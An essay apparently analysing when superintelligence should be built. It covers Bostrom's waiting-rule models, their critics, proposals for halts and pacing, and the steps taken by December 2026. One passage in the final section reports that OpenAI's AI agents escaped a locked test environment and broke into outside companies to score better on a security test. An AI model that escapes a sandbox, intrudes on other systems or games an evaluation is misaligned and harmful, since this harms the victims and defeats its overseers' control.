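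| Who counts | Yearly loss while waiting | Fall in s that justifies another year, from 20% | Best wait if a tenth of s goes each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity as a whole | 0.1% | 0.08 points | 29 years |
| People now alive, at the actual death rate | 0.9% | 0.72 points | 9 years |
| People now alive, at Bostrom's constant rate | 2.5% | 2.0 points | 5 months |

The last wait is shorter than Bostrom's eight months because this rule doesn't count the years people live before the launch. With the actual death rate, even someone who cares only about people alive now should wait about nine years in this example, until the risk falls to 8%. Bostrom's main point stands, since 8% is still a very large risk to accept. But the case for hurrying is much weaker than in his simplest model.

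### Fast at first, then slow

Bostrom's later models distinguish the years before AGI exists from the period after it exists but before anyone deploys it widely. In the earlier years, researchers can only study weaker systems. Once they have AGI, they can test it and use it to speed up their own work, so safety should improve quickly for a while. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing AGI quickly and then taking time before deploying it widely. In one example, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for another year, and much more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years, and by then the risk is down to about 10%.

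He also argues that developers should let test results determine the launch date instead of fixing it in advance. In his model, a system with a passage risk of 10% passes a test nine times out of ten, and one with a risk of 20% passes eight times. Such tests can expose a terrible system but can hardly distinguish between these two. They are also useless if the people in charge will launch regardless of the results.

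The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and may not live through a long delay, so Bostrom thinks they should generally prefer an earlier launch than young, comfortable people should. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore shorten the wait.

### Who gets a say

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's analysis ignores future generations and treats people as if they cared about little except the length and comfort of their own lives. He suspects that most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a thousand years of life. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

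Bostrom notes that s can also stand for the expected share of people who die. The simple rule would then justify a launch certain to kill 97% of humanity, provided the other 3% lived for 1,400 years. Few people would accept that, which suggests most of us don't judge such choices by adding up years of life.

A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that the paper's reasoning would have led earlier generations to risk everything on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't regard this way of counting as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. Another reader defended it, arguing that people show little concern for distant generations in how they vote, save and have children. But governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years, and most people would surely regard the end of humanity as a disaster even if everyone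 now alive died peacefully.

In his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than ten million years. People who agree on every fact about AI may therefore still disagree about timing, only because they disagree about whose lives count.

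### A halt

Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban on advanced AI, covering both research into better algorithms and the computers that could train such AI. Bostrom notes that their proposed treaty has no end date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps with the help of people genetically engineered to be more intelligent.

The waiting rule shows why they would accept such a long delay. Suppose s is 95% today and a long halt would bring it down to 50%. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, a halt of up to about 2,300 years would still improve humanity's chances. If s is 20%, a 50-year halt has to bring it below 16% to be worthwhile. That is a modest reduction for half a century of research, so a long halt can be justified even if doom isn't nearly certain, provided the halt works and people use the time to reduce s.

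The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, made a narrower proposal in his 2025 essay "Keep the Future Human". He thinks the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system, and would let companies keep building powerful tools that don't combine all three. He proposes hard limits of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running one. A computer running at the second limit would reach the first in about 116 days. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm caused by systems that combine all three properties.

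Better algorithms would weaken limits on computing power. If the computing power needed for a given result fell by two-thirds every year, then after five years a model within the limit could do what once took 243 times as much computing power. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit or, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, also restrict research into better algorithms, which is far harder to inspect than a data centre.

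A halt could also fail because somebody cheats. Inspectors could look for missing chips, unexplained demand for electricity, and researchers who suddenly stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. Bostrom adds that an exemption for national security could move the work into the military, with less public oversight.

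A halt that works too well could become permanent, which would itself be a form of lock-in. Suppose five governments must all agree before the halt can be lifted, and in any decade each has an even chance of being willing. All five are willing in one decade out of 32, so it takes about 220 years to reach even odds of lifting it. Bostrom describes how a halt could also persist if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, because each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades. Signs that a halt is becoming permanent would include extensions that don't state what evidence would end it, cuts to safety research because the danger seems to have passed, and penalties for arguing that the halt should end. The police powers needed to enforce the halt could also outlast its purpose.

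In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a July interview, Ord said that a ban on superintelligence is possible, and so is a treaty on it between the United States and China. He would start with an immediate ban on AI whose written reasoning people cannot monitor. That ban would require giving up much less than a general halt, and its success or failure would show whether governments can enforce anything larger.

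### Pacing

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in an open letter to back international work on the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that the signatories asked for the ability to slow down if it ever becomes necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the letter in similar terms. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz argues for starting early because companies and governments will have to cooperate, and if they lay no groundwork, they will find out too late that they can't.

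Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how people build it and is not fixed. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, since authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits. But he thinks developers have reached the most dangerous period and must go slowly enough to get through it safely. He outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced development.

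*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei suggests a speed limit, under which a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. A fixed wait sets a minimum time for each generation, even in a runaway process. A 90-day wait would lengthen a six-month generation to about nine months, and a one-month generation to about four. However fast research becomes, a company could go through no more than six generations a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day one.

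A small reduction in risk would also justify the wait. A 75-day delay is worthwhile under the rule for waiting if it lowers a passage risk of 20% by at least 0.016 percentage points, or 0.15 points if only people now alive count.

A law that makes companies wait between models would have to define what counts as a new one. A company that updates one system every day might claim that it never makes a new model, and a company that has to wait could aim for a larger jump each time. If companies aimed for larger jumps, regulators would see capability rise by more from one generation to the next. It would also be a bad sign if evaluators' objections never delayed anything. Bostrom fears rules that add paperwork and slow useful products without reducing the real danger.

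Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different limit on the day Amodei published. They want developers to adopt a shared ceiling on how far AI may surpass people, and to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. They warn that even perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This proposal addresses the size of each jump, which a waiting period does not, but it needs a measure of intelligence that still works for systems smarter than the people testing them.

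A leading company can also slow down on its own, using up its lead over rivals. Bostrom finds this attractive because it needs no new government powers and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But the leading companies are only a few months apart, so a pause by the leader gains little time unless the others join it.

### Does pacing protect the leader?

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science advisers, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. He argues that big companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, while firms that make many small custom models cannot. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.03% of the $65 billion a year that Anthropic was earning in September 2026, but half the revenue of a startup that earns $40 million.

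How much this matters depends on where the law sets its threshold. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks said in October that a bill drafted by Anthropic covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and would eventually catch most of Silicon Valley. He has a point about the threshold. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of that size costs about $14 million, and the price will keep falling. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by setting a higher threshold and adjusting it as costs fall. But VandeHei and Allen report safety advocates' warnings that small models anyone can download and alter are dangerous too, and a law that covered only the largest models would miss these.

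Other critics object to Anthropic being the one to call for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that unregulated competition is likely to end badly, but points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slower one. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports similar doubts about a call for a pause that came days after the company filed for that sale. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes an unfavorable response outside Anthropic.

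A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, and these critics mostly give reasons not to let Anthropic write the details. Amodei admits that he wants Anthropic to lead so that others copy its safety practices, but that its lead also speeds up the whole field. One test of his sincerity is whether he would accept rules that made Anthropic lose its lead. He says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but the promise means little until he says what evidence would convince him.

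### Speed

The best case for speed combines several arguments. With every year of delay, about 62 million people lose whatever chance they had of a much longer life. The world also stays exposed to pandemics, nuclear war and misuse of the AI it already has, some of which better AI could help to prevent. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, faster progress can shorten the time the world spends at dangerous levels of technology. If democracies stop developing AI, other countries may continue.

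The arguments against delay are strongest when the transition carries little risk or when waiting does nothing to reduce that risk. Under the rule, either condition is enough to justify going ahead. The arguments are weakest when even modest safety work helps, because lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million people now alive. That is more than would die because of a year's delay, even if superintelligence could prevent every death.

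Under Bostrom's version, developers move quickly until AGI exists and then pause, so the plan depends on someone being able to stop at the right moment. A company that has raced to AGI with rivals a few months behind will find stopping hardest just when it would do the most good. Supporters of this plan should therefore want the means of pausing in place beforehand, as the employees request in their letter. They could also watch how companies behave in smaller cases. If a company releases a model on schedule after the model fails the company's own tests, there is little reason to expect the company to wait when far more money is at stake. Another warning sign would be capability doubling while measured safety barely improves, because the pause would then have to be much longer than the plan allows.

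### Making the middle habitable

Some philosophers would prefer that humanity pause for a while partway through the transition. Ord's *The Precipice* proposes that humanity first reduce the risk of catastrophe to a low and stable level, then spend a long time working out what it wants, and only then make irreversible choices. He and MacAskill call the middle stage the long reflection. MacAskill's related idea is to aim for viatopia, his term for a society that can still work out which future to pursue. It would have little risk of catastrophe, power spread among many people, and room for different moral views to compete by argument.

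This plan suits people who doubt that they can tell which outcome is better, but the middle has to be much safer than the present. Humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving there for a thousand years only if the background risk were about 0.01% a year, a tenth of the figure used above. Some advanced AI would probably help to reduce the risk that far, so people might have to go through part of the dangerous transition before they could pause to think.

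Hanson has called the long reflection a terrible idea because he doubts that anyone powerful enough to enforce it would ever give up that power. A shorter reflection with less control would reduce this danger, but would make it easier for someone to take what the others had agreed to leave alone.

One remedy is to make the commitments of this period explicitly temporary, so that each lapses unless people renew it. Such limits have a mixed record. Britain brought back income tax in 1842 as a temporary measure, and it still formally expires every April, but Parliament has renewed it each time. The US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, which Congress passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, did lapse in 2004. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 instead left rival territorial claims unresolved and barred new ones, and for more than sixty years nobody has divided up the continent. But nobody had much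 to gain by settling Antarctica, whereas control of superintelligence or of space could be extremely valuable.

A ban's chance of being renewed depends heavily on the voting rule. If each of the five governments in the earlier example has an even chance of supporting renewal, a rule that all five must agree gives the ban about a 3% chance of surviving. If any three can renew it, the chance is 50%. The first rule makes the ban too fragile to be much use, while a rule that all five must agree to end it makes it nearly permanent. A majority vote avoids both problems, but it lets three governments overrule the other two.

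Renewing temporary arrangements without debate would suggest that the transition was becoming permanent, as would a steady narrowing of the opinions people could safely express. A sign of the opposite failure would be a growing gap in power, with one government or company using the transition to prepare for what came after.

### What had been done by December 2026

Some companies had slowed down, at least briefly. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies to score better on a security test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training its models. OpenAI paused some of its work twice more, in August and September, and had resumed by early October. Amodei confirmed in November that Anthropic had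 pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Anthropic had also let outside evaluators start work inside the company.

On 29 September six companies signed an accord at the White House. It provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight, but Mascellino (2026) describes it as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. But Open Magazine reported in *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* that Washington was considering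 whether to give the accord legal force.

Governments had mostly talked. The United States had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack but would not slow anyone's AI development. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it.

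| Step | What it was by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses in training | Action by one company, already over |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Action by one company |
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic | Voluntary commitment, under way |
| White House accord | Voluntary commitment by six companies |
| US–China incident hotline | Government commitment to share information, with no limit on development |
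| Amodei's law and OpenAI's shared limits | Proposals |
| British compact | Proposal |

None of these steps required any developer to slow down. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing. They also reported that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to stop training new models. The voluntary delays were small compared with the acceleration they were meant to offset. If Anthropic stopped all its research for six weeks every year and otherwise worked at the doubled pace METR measured, it would still advance about 1.8 times as fast as before October 2025.
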